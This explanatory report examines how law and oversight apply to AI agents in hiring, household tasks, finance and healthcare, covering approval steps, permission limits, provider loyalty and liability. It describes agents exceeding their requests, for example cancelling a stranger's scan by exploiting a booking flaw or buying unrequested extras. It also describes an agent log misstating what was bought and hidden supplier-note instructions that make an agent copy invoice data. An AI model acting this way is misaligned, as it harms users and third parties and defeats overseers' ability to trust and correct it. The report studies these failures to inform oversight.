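All these laws are easiest to apply when someone is clearly refused, but an agent can settle an outcome without refusing anyone. For example, an employer gives its agent 200 applications for a warehouse job, and every applicant has forgotten to attach a forklift licence. The agent ranks them, sends reminders to the 90 it rates highest and closes the other 110 files after two weeks. A manager then chooses whom to interview from the completed applications. Nobody has rejected the 110 applicants, and the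 only problem on record is a missing document.

Under Article 22, the employer could argue that these people ended their own applications by not sending the licence. An applicant could reply that the other 90 made the same mistake and got a second chance. The SCHUFA judgment supports the applicant, because the court refused to treat a step that largely determined the outcome as mere preparation. The applicant's argument would be weaker if many people completed their applications without a reminder.

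Colorado's law seems better suited to this case because it covers any "decision, determination, or action" and lists ranking as an example of influence. It excludes "administrative routing" and "workflow management" only if they do not materially influence who is selected. The employer could not avoid the law by describing the reminders as office administration.

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required an institution to tell people if missing information was the reason for the outcome, and what it still needed. One example was a job applicant dropped before the interview stage. The department has since revised the draft. Even with this rule, an applicant could get a letter truthfully saying "your licence was missing" and not learn from it that the agent had reminded 90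 other people.

American credit law has a simpler solution, which long predates AI agents. A lender that receives an incomplete application must either give its reasons for refusing or send a written notice that lists the missing information, sets a reasonable deadline and warns that it will otherwise stop considering the application. This duty applies whether or not letting the file lapse counts as a decision. If employers had the same duty, each of the 110 applicants would have received either the reasons for their rejection or a notice that the licence was missing.

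Discrimination law doesn't require a clear moment of refusal either. Suppose 100 of the 200 applicants are women, and the agent reminds 60 men and 30 women. If everyone who gets a reminder sends the licence and nobody else does, 60% of the men and 30% of the women remain under consideration. The women's rate is half the men's, and federal guidelines treat a rate below four-fifths as a rough sign of adverse impact. A plaintiff normally has to identify the practice that caused the difference, but a court can treat the whole process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis.

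This protection has gaps too. A woman whose file lapsed would not know about the reminders, and only the employer would have the figures. If the agent had reminded 45 men and 45 women chosen at random, the process would have been just as arbitrary for the other 110, but they would have no sex discrimination claim.

### Measured effects in hiring, lending and scheduling

The largest experiment on an agent in hiring suggests that software can change who gets a job even when people make every final decision. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company to randomly assign 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed the interviews and decided whom to hire.

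Applicants interviewed by the agent received 12% more job offers, were 18% more likely to start work and were 17% more likely to still be in the job a month later. When applicants had a choice, 78% picked the agent. The agent seems to have helped both applicants and employers, at least in this type of job. But the only planned difference in the experiment was who asked the questions, so a law limited to the final decision would miss much of an agent's influence.

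Research on lending is less reassuring. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave language models real loan applications and varied only the applicant's race and credit score. Black applicants needed a score about 120 points higher than white applicants to get the same approval rate. Telling the models to avoid bias removed the gap in approvals. These models are now old, and the study tested recommendations rather than a working lender. Still, one line of instructions may determine whether a system discriminates, so a regulator would need to test the lender's actual setup rather than the model alone.

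Scheduling can also treat people unequally. Many clinics use software to predict which patients will miss an appointment and book them into slots that are already taken. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris, Blount and colleagues, 2022) found that this method made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients. Colorado's law lists "routine scheduling" among the low-stakes processes it normally excludes. This exclusion makes sense for choosing between two free afternoons, but not if the schedule determines who gets care in time.

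### When the agent works for the person it harms

The household agent can do similar damage to the person it works for, even when no institution has refused that person anything. Suppose its user asks it to keep the calendar manageable and household costs down. It postpones an appointment with a heart specialist by four months because it clashes with a work trip. It lets the home insurance expire because the premium has risen, and it declines a job interview that falls on the same day as a school event.

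Article 22 of the GDPR might still apply if a company runs the agent. The regulation exempts people who handle data for purely household purposes, but not companies that provide them with the means to do so. The provider would probably rely on its contract with the user or the user's consent to justify the agent's decisions, and would then have to let the user contest them and get a human to intervene. But an employee of the provider cannot make the clinic restore the appointment or the employer restore the interview. Someone who runs an open-source agent on a home computer may have no provider to complain to.

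Colorado's law could be read to cover the declined interview, because declining it is an action about a consumer that relates to access to a job, and the provider may do business in the state. But the legislature plainly had employers and lenders in mind. The law's main remedies are a notice within 30 days and a chance for the institution to reconsider. By then the employer may have hired somebody else, and the provider has no power to reopen the vacancy.

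Ordinary safeguards can also fail when an agent manages a user's inbox. An insurer normally emails customers before a policy ends so that they can renew it or look elsewhere. The agent may read the email, decide that the policy is too expensive and archive the email. The insurer has done what it should, but the user may not learn that the policy has ended until after a fire.

### Why human advisers need a licence

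Society restricts which people may do some of these tasks. Doctors have to qualify and register, and can lose the right to practise. Lawyers must keep clients' secrets and avoid conflicts of interest. In the UK, anyone who gives regulated financial advice as a business needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

| What the agent does | Closest human equivalent | Does that person need a licence? | What the user can do afterwards |
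|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the heart appointment by four months | A relative or secretary, or a doctor who judges that the delay is safe | Only the doctor | Ask for an earlier appointment, if there is one |
| Lets the home insurance expire | An insurance broker | Usually | Buy a new policy, which will not cover an earlier fire |
| Declines the interview | A friend or career coach | No | Ask the employer to reconsider |

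Licensing covers professional judgement more than the administrative step that follows. A secretary can move an appointment without medical training because a doctor or the patient has normally decided whether it can wait. The agent does both jobs. It may move the appointment without assessing whether a four-month delay is dangerous, but the effect is the same as deciding that the delay is safe.

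Requiring a licence for every such agent would be too broad, since it would cover even agents that book haircuts. It could also take help away from people who cannot afford a professional. A narrower rule could require the agent to ask the user before it delays medical care, ends insurance or turns down work, because a secretary would ask in those cases too.

### What the Mills Review found

Regulators have examined this problem most directly in finance. *The Mills Review* (Sheldon Mills, 2026), commissioned by the FCA's board, considers how AI could change consumer finance by 2030. It drew on 140 written submissions and, according to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), a survey of more than 5,000 consumers.

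One in five British adults was already open to letting AI make financial decisions for them, especially about debt, pensions and investments. About 26% trusted general tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, though few realised that the usual routes to compensation would not apply. Only 9% use traditional advisers, so for many people the realistic alternative to AI is no advice.

The Mills Review describes five roles for the human, in order of increasing AI autonomy:

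1. An operator uses AI as a tool.
2. A collaborator plans and acts together with it.
3. Someone in the consultant role gets recommendations from AI and makes the decision.
4. An approver authorises actions that AI has prepared.
5. An observer sets limits and watches the results while AI acts continuously.

Users of Muse and Dots are mostly approvers when they spend money. The household user whose insurance expired was an observer, but saw little of what was happening.

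Mills concludes that the UK's financial rules work well for the first three roles but are harder to apply to the last two. The main example is the Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for their customers. It applies whatever technology a firm uses, but the firm must be able to show that customers understand what they are buying, which becomes difficult if an agent makes thousands of small choices. Consenting once at the start may not be enough, and customers may lose money before they notice anything wrong.

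A larger difficulty is that the Consumer Duty binds only firms the FCA regulates. Whether a company needs authorisation depends on its activities, and a general-purpose assistant can influence a customer's choice without clearly carrying out a regulated activity. A customer whose insurer's own agent wrongly let a policy lapse could invoke the Duty and complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but might be able to do neither if a general-purpose assistant made the same mistake.

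Mills recommended that the FCA consider reviewing this boundary within three to six months, which would mean by January 2027. A&O Shearman expects the review to go ahead and the Consumer Duty to stay unchanged, with new guidance on how it applies to autonomous AI (*Report issued by the Mills Review*, 2026). Mills also wants the FCA to help develop a trusted protocol for agents. Users could then give an agent limited permissions and withdraw them, and investigators could trace what it did.

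### Do these laws already fit?

Many lawyers and regulators would say that laws like these need little change because they regulate outcomes. An employer may not discriminate, whether it makes the decision by hand, with a spreadsheet or through an agent. Under Colorado's law, using automated technology does not "excuse, justify, or provide a defense to" any other legal obligation. Mills calls the UK's framework "sound", and the firms and organisations that responded to the review wanted clearer guidance rather than a new system.

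This view is persuasive for institutions. The employer with 200 applicants chose the agent, set the two-week limit and benefits from the result, so it makes sense to hold the employer responsible for who lost their chance. A separate law for agents could even help employers, because they could argue that their software isn't really an agent. The weaknesses are mostly practical. People cannot challenge a process they don't know about, and Colorado's new law gives them no right to sue if the required notice never arrives.

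The view is much less convincing for personal agents, because rules about outcomes work only if someone has a duty to deliver the outcome. The specialist's clinic, the insurer and the employer all did what the agent asked, and the user had authorised the agent to ask. The FCA could extend its boundary to cover the insurance decision, but the heart appointment and the job interview are not financial services. A user who lost either would still have to rely on whatever the agent's provider owes under contract, negligence or product liability law.

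## Does asking for approval keep a person in charge?

An approval step makes an agent wait until a person agrees to an action. This keeps the person in charge only if they can see what is wrong with the action and are paying enough attention to stop it. In experiments, people often miss an agent's errors or agree to things they never asked for. Approval steps therefore need to be backed by limits that apply even when nobody is looking closely.

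### How people supervise agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most data, covering millions of interactions. Many of them involve Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. By default, it asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

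Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that they switch from approving actions to watching and stepping in, though it concedes that they may be attempting harder tasks. Software also suits this kind of supervision because programmers can test it before release, while someone watching an agent send €1,200 has nothing to test and only seconds to react.

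Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 40 actions a day would do something irreversible about every three days. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, so the rate could be higher for agents that mainly make payments and bookings. About 73% of the actions seemed to involve a person in some way, but this is an upper bound, because the model that classified the actions sometimes mislabeled them as involving a person.

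Anthropic advises governments to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require approval of every action. The company sells agents and gains from fewer interruptions. Its proposal also depends on monitoring tools, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that only five of 30 agents let users watch critical actions live.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may be harmless. In a survey of 115 software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026), 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. People probably overstate their care in such surveys.

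### Approving a goal, a plan or a payment

A person can give approval at several points:

- **The goal.** The user says "pay the household bills" and sees none of the payments.
- **The plan.** The agent lists the bills, amounts and dates before it starts. The user can correct a misunderstanding, but not a problem that arises later.
- **Each action.** The user confirms every payment, booking and message.
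- **Exceptional actions.** The agent asks only in certain cases. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a test of personal agents, uses a simple rule: ask if an action is irreversible, affects other people or spends money.
- **The result.** The user checks afterwards, which helps only if someone can still undo the action.

Approving goals and plans matches how people already divide the work. According to Anthropic, people in coding sessions make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Which account number to use for the roofer is a decision about how, so a user could approve a sensible plan and still lose the €1,200.

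Checking an agent's work along the way can save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents that made mistakes. About 81% preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming only at the end. Intermediate checks also cut completion time by about 14%, because an early error no longer spoiled the whole task. However, the experiment measured time spent on work that people could redo, while most bank transfers can't be undone.

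People can miss an agent's errors when they check its work afterwards. In one test in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), the agent's log showed that it had put three items in an online shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two. A clearer display later helped 12 people find errors faster, but it did not make their judgments meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. A user who wants to know what an agent bought should therefore check the shop's confirmation rather than the agent's summary.

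### What the request has to show

Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested approval requests on 80 volunteers. Each saw one type of request and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

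| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

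Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from arranging them better could be due to chance. Even with the best version, people let through almost a quarter of the unsafe actions and took twice as long as they did with the short description.

A request that reads "Pay €1,200 for roof repairs?" would give the user almost no useful information. A better request would include the user's original instruction, the full account number and a warning that the number came from an old e-mail about a different job. These facts should come from the software that records the agent's actions, because an agent that has misread an e-mail will describe its mistake as correct. The user also needs to know whether they could get the money back, and needs time to phone the roofer.

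### Why people approve errors

People deferred to automated advice before agents became common. *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) reports an experiment that rewarded good decisions. Participants often followed AI advice even when it contradicted the available information or their own judgement, leaving themselves and third parties worse off.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports similar results from five newer experiments. People with access to mostly wrong AI advice almost stopped admitting that they did not know an answer, and they became more confident. Paying them for accuracy only partly corrected this.

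Those experiments tested advice, but people also miss errors in work that an agent has already done. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden fault. Participants fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but seeing a failure may make people more careful only briefly.

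*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the experiment closest to household use. In it, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested.

People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the ones they hadn't requested. Of these 34 people, 12 let the agent add $12 of travel insurance, 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet, and 11 let it buy a $25 airport lounge pass. Some may have welcomed the extras, and no real money was at stake.

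For a second group, an AI reviewer allowed the actions it considered safe and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven actions that users hadn't requested, but users approved them 46% of the time, so the failures came from the users' decisions.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked about actions they had not requested, they approved two-thirds of them. Like the other two groups, they felt in control. They saw fewer requests than the first group (11 instead of 18 on average) but blocked less. The comparison is imperfect, because people saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about and Yan did not assign everyone in this group at random. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that people automatically look harder when an agent asks less often.

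### Forty requests a day

Suppose a café owner's agent makes 40 requests a day for payments, orders, refunds and bookings. At ten seconds each, reviewing them takes almost seven minutes. Ten seconds is realistic, since the people in Yan's first group spent about eight seconds on each request. If the agent asks only about payments above €200, and there are two of these a day, review takes 20 seconds.

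Over 300 working days, the agent makes 12,000 requests. If 0.5% are wrong, that is 60 errors. If the errors are spread evenly across the requests, three are above the limit and 57 below it. Suppose each large error costs €1,000 and each small one €20. Without any review, the café would lose €4,140 a year. The table shows what it still loses if the owner catches a given share of the errors they see.

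| Share of errors caught | Review all 40 requests | Review only the two above €200 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 errors missed, €414 lost | 57.3 errors missed, €1,440 lost |
| 60% | 24 errors missed, €1,656 lost | 58.2 errors missed, €2,340 lost |
| 30% | 42 errors missed, €2,898 lost | 59.1 errors missed, €3,240 lost |

If the owner is equally attentive either way, reviewing everything always prevents more losses than using the spending limit. But if the owner catches only 30% of errors when tired by 40 requests a day, and 90% when reviewing just two, the spending limit cuts the loss by about half, from €2,898 to €1,440. Reviewing everything loses less money than the limit only if the owner still catches more than about 65% of errors. Even an owner who never tires would spend almost 32 extra hours a year to save €1,026, or about €32 an hour.

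The errors that a person no longer sees are not all minor. An agent can cancel a booking, e-mail a customer's details to the wrong person or let the insurance lapse without reaching the spending limit, because none of these actions involves a payment. Letting the insurance lapse even appears to save money. A fraudster who guesses the limit can also send invoices just under it, for example for €190. The agent should therefore also ask before certain kinds of action, whatever they cost.

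A business can measure how often its reviewers catch an agent's mistakes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests sending reviewers deliberately wrong proposals that are blocked from taking effect, and recording how long reviewers take and how often they refuse. If approval turns out to be a formality, the firm should treat the agent as more autonomous than its policy describes. The same test would suit a manager who signs off an agent's ranking of job applicants. It also matters for the AI Act's human oversight duty, which Gardhouse and colleagues consider ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

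### Limits that need less attention

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 research proposals with five commercial agents. It finds that the commercial products often let users choose only between answering a stream of permission requests and handing the decision to an AI reviewer they barely control.

Such reviewers reduce interruptions but also make mistakes. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reports that only about 7% of chats are interrupted when its reviewer is switched on. In Anthropic's tests, its reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic says that in the cases it missed, the reviewer usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved.

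Fixed limits are simpler because they do not require anyone to judge what the user meant. Each prevents some errors and makes the agent less useful:

| Limit | What it would prevent | What would still get through | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of €500 per payment | The €1,200 transfer to a stranger | Smaller wrong payments and all cancellations | The user must pay large bills personally, including the roofer's real one |
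| List of permitted payees | Payments to fake shops and unknown accounts | A wrong amount, or a second payment, to someone on the list | The agent cannot buy from a cheaper new shop until the user adds it |
| One-day delay before irreversible actions | Errors that someone notices within the day | Errors that nobody looks for | The agent misses same-day offers and may pay urgent bills late |
| Narrow permissions, such as viewing appointments but not changing them | The cancelled scan | Errors in whatever the agent may still do | The user must make the changes by hand |

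The bank, the payment service or the software around the model has to enforce these limits, since a model may not follow an instruction. The limits must include a monthly total as well as a cap on each payment, or three wrong payments of €400 would all go through. The list of payees must include account numbers as well as names.

If a payee list stopped two of the café's three large errors, its expected loss would fall from €4,140 to €2,140 even if the owner approved everything else without looking. That is less than the €2,898 lost when a tired owner reviews all 40 requests. Updating the list takes a few minutes whenever the café changes suppliers.

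Delaying actions before they take effect still requires someone to review them, but the user can check a whole day's pending actions together, when it suits them. A delay works well for cancelling a hospital scan two months away, but badly for cancelling one tomorrow morning, because the hospital needs to know quickly.

Narrow permissions can reduce the number of approval requests. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported 84% fewer requests when Claude Code ran in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can act freely without touching anything else. Anthropic calls sandboxes high-maintenance because someone has to set up each new ability. A household could do something similar by giving the agent a separate account that holds €300. That would cap the household's losses at that amount, but bills would go unpaid whenever the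 balance ran out.

An agent can combine these measures by sorting actions into the three groups described in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026): those it must never take, those it may take freely, and those that need a person's approval. An action's group depends on whether it can be undone and how much damage it could do. A household's agent might pay the rent without asking, ask before moving a medical appointment, and never send money to an account added less than a day earlier. If the groups are too broad, the agent blocks harmless actions, and if they are too detailed, they are hard to maintain. The people in Yan's experiment chose "ask" for four rules out of five, so many users may never set firm limits themselves and would depend on the provider's built-in ones.

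## What does the company behind an agent owe its user and others?

The provider that sets an agent's built-in limits must not mislead users, but no general rule requires it to put their interests before its own. When an agent does damage, the law gives more protection to people who are injured than to people who only lose money.

### How a provider's interests can affect the choice

Economists use the term "principal-agent problem" for what can go wrong when one person relies on another to act for them. For example, an estate agent who earns a commission may prefer a quick sale to a high price. Kolt traces the problem to hidden information, discretion and conflicting interests, and finds all three in AI agents.

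A user can rarely tell beforehand whether a general-purpose agent is good at a specialised job, and may not be able to tell afterwards whether it did the job well. An instruction such as "buy a good dishwasher" also leaves the agent a lot of discretion. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But companies build agents for profit, and could use what an agent learns about its user for marketing or to train new models.

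Bonuses do not motivate software, and an agent programmed to care about its own money would have the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to prevent. Incentives also cannot fix the many agent failures that come from a lack of competence.

The provider does respond to incentives, which can help or harm the user. Suppose one shop sells a dishwasher for €500 and pays the provider a 5% commission, while another sells the same dishwasher for €480 and pays no commission. If the agent buys from the first shop, the user loses €20 and the provider gains €25. Like the people in Anthropic's market experiment, the user may never notice. A company has a similar conflict when its agent recommends the company's own products, as a bank's savings assistant might.

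### What a duty of loyalty would add

A human agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty. The agent may not secretly profit from the principal's deals, help the other side, compete with the principal or use the principal's confidential information for other purposes. Kolt discusses several ways to adapt this duty to AI. The law could require an AI agent to tell its user about possible conflicts of interest and to keep information confidential if sharing it would harm the user. It could also presume disloyalty unless the agent can justify its choice.

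Under that presumption, the provider would have to show why the agent bought the €500 dishwasher. Faster delivery might be a good enough reason. The evidence should come from a record of the offers the agent compared, not from the agent's explanation.

Loyalty is harder to define when users' interests conflict. If one user's agent buys a bicycle from another user's agent and the same company provides both, the company cannot get both users the best price. A human agent can act for both sides if both agree, but Kolt considers it impractical to get informed consent from all the users of a popular system. A narrower duty would only forbid the provider to let its own gain influence an agent's choices. This would avoid much of the difficulty, because nobody would have to define the best bicycle or the best price.

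Courts might not create a duty of loyalty themselves. In August 2025, the UK Supreme Court ruled on car dealers who had arranged customers' loans and taken commission from the lenders. It held that the dealers had not undertaken to put customers first, because they were plainly pursuing their own interest in selling cars. One customer, Marcus Johnson, still won under consumer credit law, partly because the commission was 55% of the total charge for his loan and he had not been told its size. A provider that advertises an agent as working "for you" comes closer to promising loyalty than a car dealer does, though it may disclaim that duty in its terms of service.

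### What consumer law already forbids

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) holds a business responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. One of its examples, which closely resembles a shopping agent, is a deal-comparison service that asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The service's results must fit what the customer asked for, and it must disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

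A provider that promises to find the cheapest dishwasher cannot steer its users to a more expensive one to earn a commission. But if it promises only "help with shopping" and clearly discloses the commission, it could probably still favour the shop that pays. EU law bans search results that hide payments for a higher ranking, and US federal law bans deceptive practices in general. These rules require providers to be honest about a conflict of interest but do not require them to avoid it.

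Disclosure is also less useful when the agent makes the purchase itself, because the user may see the notice only after paying, if at all. The UK has gone further with investment advisers, who since the end of 2012 have not been allowed to take commission from the companies whose products they recommend to ordinary investors. A similar ban for agents would remove the conflict in the dishwasher example, but it could make free-to-use agents harder to fund.

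### Negligence and foreseeable harm

A loyal agent can still make mistakes. Someone who suffers from one and has no contract with the provider will usually have to prove negligence. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a claimant in England must show that:

- the defendant owed them a duty of care;
- the defendant fell below the required standard;
- this caused the loss;
- the loss was sufficiently foreseeable.

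American law has similar requirements. Foreseeability matters because it seems unfair to make someone pay for a freak accident. But an agent chooses its own steps, so its provider can often say that nobody predicted them. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, gives the example of a heart patient who dies after a hospital's agent wrongly moves them down the surgery list. The family would argue that software that ranks patients will foreseeably rank some wrongly. The developer would argue that nobody could have foreseen the particular chain of events. The outcome may depend on how broadly the court describes the risk.

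Abungu wants American courts to define foreseeable harm broadly when they decide whether a developer owes a duty of care. They should accept that autonomous agents can foreseeably injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (pursuing goals people didn't intend). Abungu argues that agents are unpredictable partly because developers favor performance over making systems people can understand. Courts would still examine the details when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether this caused the injury, so a careful developer could win.

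Developers could reply that nobody knows how to build an equally capable model that people fully understand. This is a reasonable defence for building the model, but a weaker one for letting it rearrange heart operations. Abungu's proposal also covers only personal injury, so it would not help someone whose agent sent money to the wrong account.

In California, a law known as AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability or point to someone else's fault. A provider can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent would do, but that argument gets weaker with every published incident. Since Australia's cyber-security agency warned about the assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, providers can hardly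 say they didn't know that agents take such shortcuts.

### What the UK's legal statement says

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by the senior judge Geoffrey Vos, published its final Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. It changed little from the January draft, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), and the taskforce still thinks existing contract and negligence law can handle most cases. Courts don't have to follow the statement, but they will probably consider it.

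Under the statement, the maker of a specialised product is more likely to owe a duty of care than the developer of a general model, who may be unable to foresee a particular use. A provider of personal agents is somewhere in between. Its product is general, but if it offers payments and bookings as features, it can foresee that some will go wrong. A&O Shearman warns that companies in the middle of the supply chain may have to compensate their customers without being able to recover the money from the model's developer.

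The taskforce also suggests ways to deal with missing evidence. If a company failed to keep records that would have shown why its system went wrong, a court could draw conclusions in the claimant's favour. If several companies' breaches contributed to the same harm, the claimant might only have to prove that each made a material contribution.

Law firms emphasise different parts of the statement. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* says that developers and businesses that use AI are likely to be liable for what it does autonomously unless the harm was unforeseeable. A&O Shearman points out that the taskforce also expects courts to struggle to hold providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless the law develops. In both summaries, much depends on what a court considers foreseeable.

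English and American negligence law usually does not compensate for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility for the claimant's finances. A company whose agent offers to manage savings might meet this condition, but one whose agent only books restaurants would not.

### Liability without fault in the EU

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) does not require claimants to prove carelessness. According to the European Parliament, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including cloud software, and treats AI providers as manufacturers. The developer of a defective model can be liable alongside the company that built it into an agent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and warnings do not make a defective product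 safe. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

The claimant must still prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works.

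All of this would suit agents well if the Directive covered the losses they most often cause. It compensates individuals only for certain kinds of damage, and purely financial loss is not one of them:

| Harm | Does the Directive cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| €1,200 paid to a stranger | No | The loss is purely financial |
| A cancelled scan that lets an illness get worse | Yes, if the agent was defective | This is a personal injury |
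| A cancelled scan that only causes annoyance | No | There is no injury, property damage or loss of data |
| Deleted family photographs | Yes, if restoring them costs money | The data was private |
| A car-rental company's deleted database | No | The data was professional |
| A job application that a biased agent ranked low | No | Discrimination alone does not count |

The start date may cause disputes too. Dots reached the European Economic Area a week before the cut-off, and it is unclear how the date applies to an online service that new customers join every day. The Directive treats a substantially modified product as new, however. An update that let an agent move money when before it could only read balances might count as such a modification, if the provider had not foreseen the change in its first risk assessment and it increased the risk.

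In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which might have helped people recover financial losses. It could have applied to lost money wherever national law compensates for it. Claimants would still have had to show that someone was at fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to the AI's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

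### Savings moved to a failed scheme

Suppose a user tells an agent to keep €20,000 of savings at the best available rate. The agent transfers the money to an investment scheme that promises 9%, and the scheme collapses. If the agent had chosen a licensed EU bank and that bank had failed, the deposit guarantee, which covers up to €100,000, would have returned the savings. This scheme had no licence, and the user's bank will say that the user authorised the payment.

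The user's best claim is probably under the contract with the provider. In the UK, a business that sells a service to consumers must use reasonable care and skill. A provider that lets its agent move savings could easily have it check the regulator's public register first, so leaving out that check looks careless. EU law requires digital services to match the contract and what consumers can reasonably expect, even if they pay with personal data instead of money. But national law decides whether consumers can claim damages.

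The provider will probably rely on its terms of service to limit what it owes. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for American users, for example, limited its liability to $100 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever was higher. Under such a cap, someone who paid $20 a month and lost $20,000 could recover at most $240. American courts often enforce these caps, with exceptions such as gross negligence in many states. In the UK, a business cannot completely exclude liability to consumers for careless service, and any cap must be fair. EU law also protects consumers against unfair terms.

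The user's own conduct could reduce the award. The UK taskforce gives the example of a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing it is dangerous. A saver who approved the transfer after a clear warning that the scheme had no licence would be in a similar position. If a court held the saver 25% responsible, the award would fall from €20,000 to €15,000.

If the scheme had secretly paid the provider a commission to send it customers, the user could also argue that the provider had misled them. If the provider owed the user a duty of loyalty, it would normally have to hand over the commission as well, even if the scheme had not failed.

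### A stranger's cancelled scan

An agent can also harm someone who has no contract with its provider. Suppose a user asks an agent to book the earliest possible scan, and the agent exploits a flaw in the hospital's booking system to cancel a stranger's appointment and take the slot. The stranger never accepted the provider's terms, so the liability cap in those terms does not apply to them, but they cannot sue under the contract either.

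If the delay lets a treatable illness get worse, the stranger could claim for negligence or, in the EU, for a defective product. Under the new Directive, the provider could not reduce its liability to the stranger by blaming the flaw in the hospital's system. A stranger who only waits longer and loses a day's pay would probably get nothing. They might not learn that an agent had cancelled the appointment unless the hospital's records showed it.

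The stranger would also find it difficult to claim from the user. Employers are often liable for an employee's wrongdoing even if they did nothing wrong themselves, but the taskforce concludes that this rule cannot make someone liable for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person. The stranger would have to show that the user was personally careless, for example by telling the agent to continue after it reported the flaw.

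The patient is better off if the hospital's own agent cancels the scan. English hospitals owe their patients a duty of care that they cannot pass on to someone else. Mishcon de Reya highlights the taskforce's conclusion that an organisation with such a duty would probably be liable for harm done by its AI, even if the organisation had not been careless in using it. The hospital could then seek a contribution from the company that supplied the agent, and the patient would not have to work out which company made the mistake.

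### What insurers exclude and offer

A right to compensation is worth little if the provider cannot pay. Insurance could help, but some insurers are withdrawing from AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury, property damage and harm from advertising, so they matter more for the cancelled scan than for the lost savings. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI. It is for professional liability policies, which would normally cover bad financial advice.

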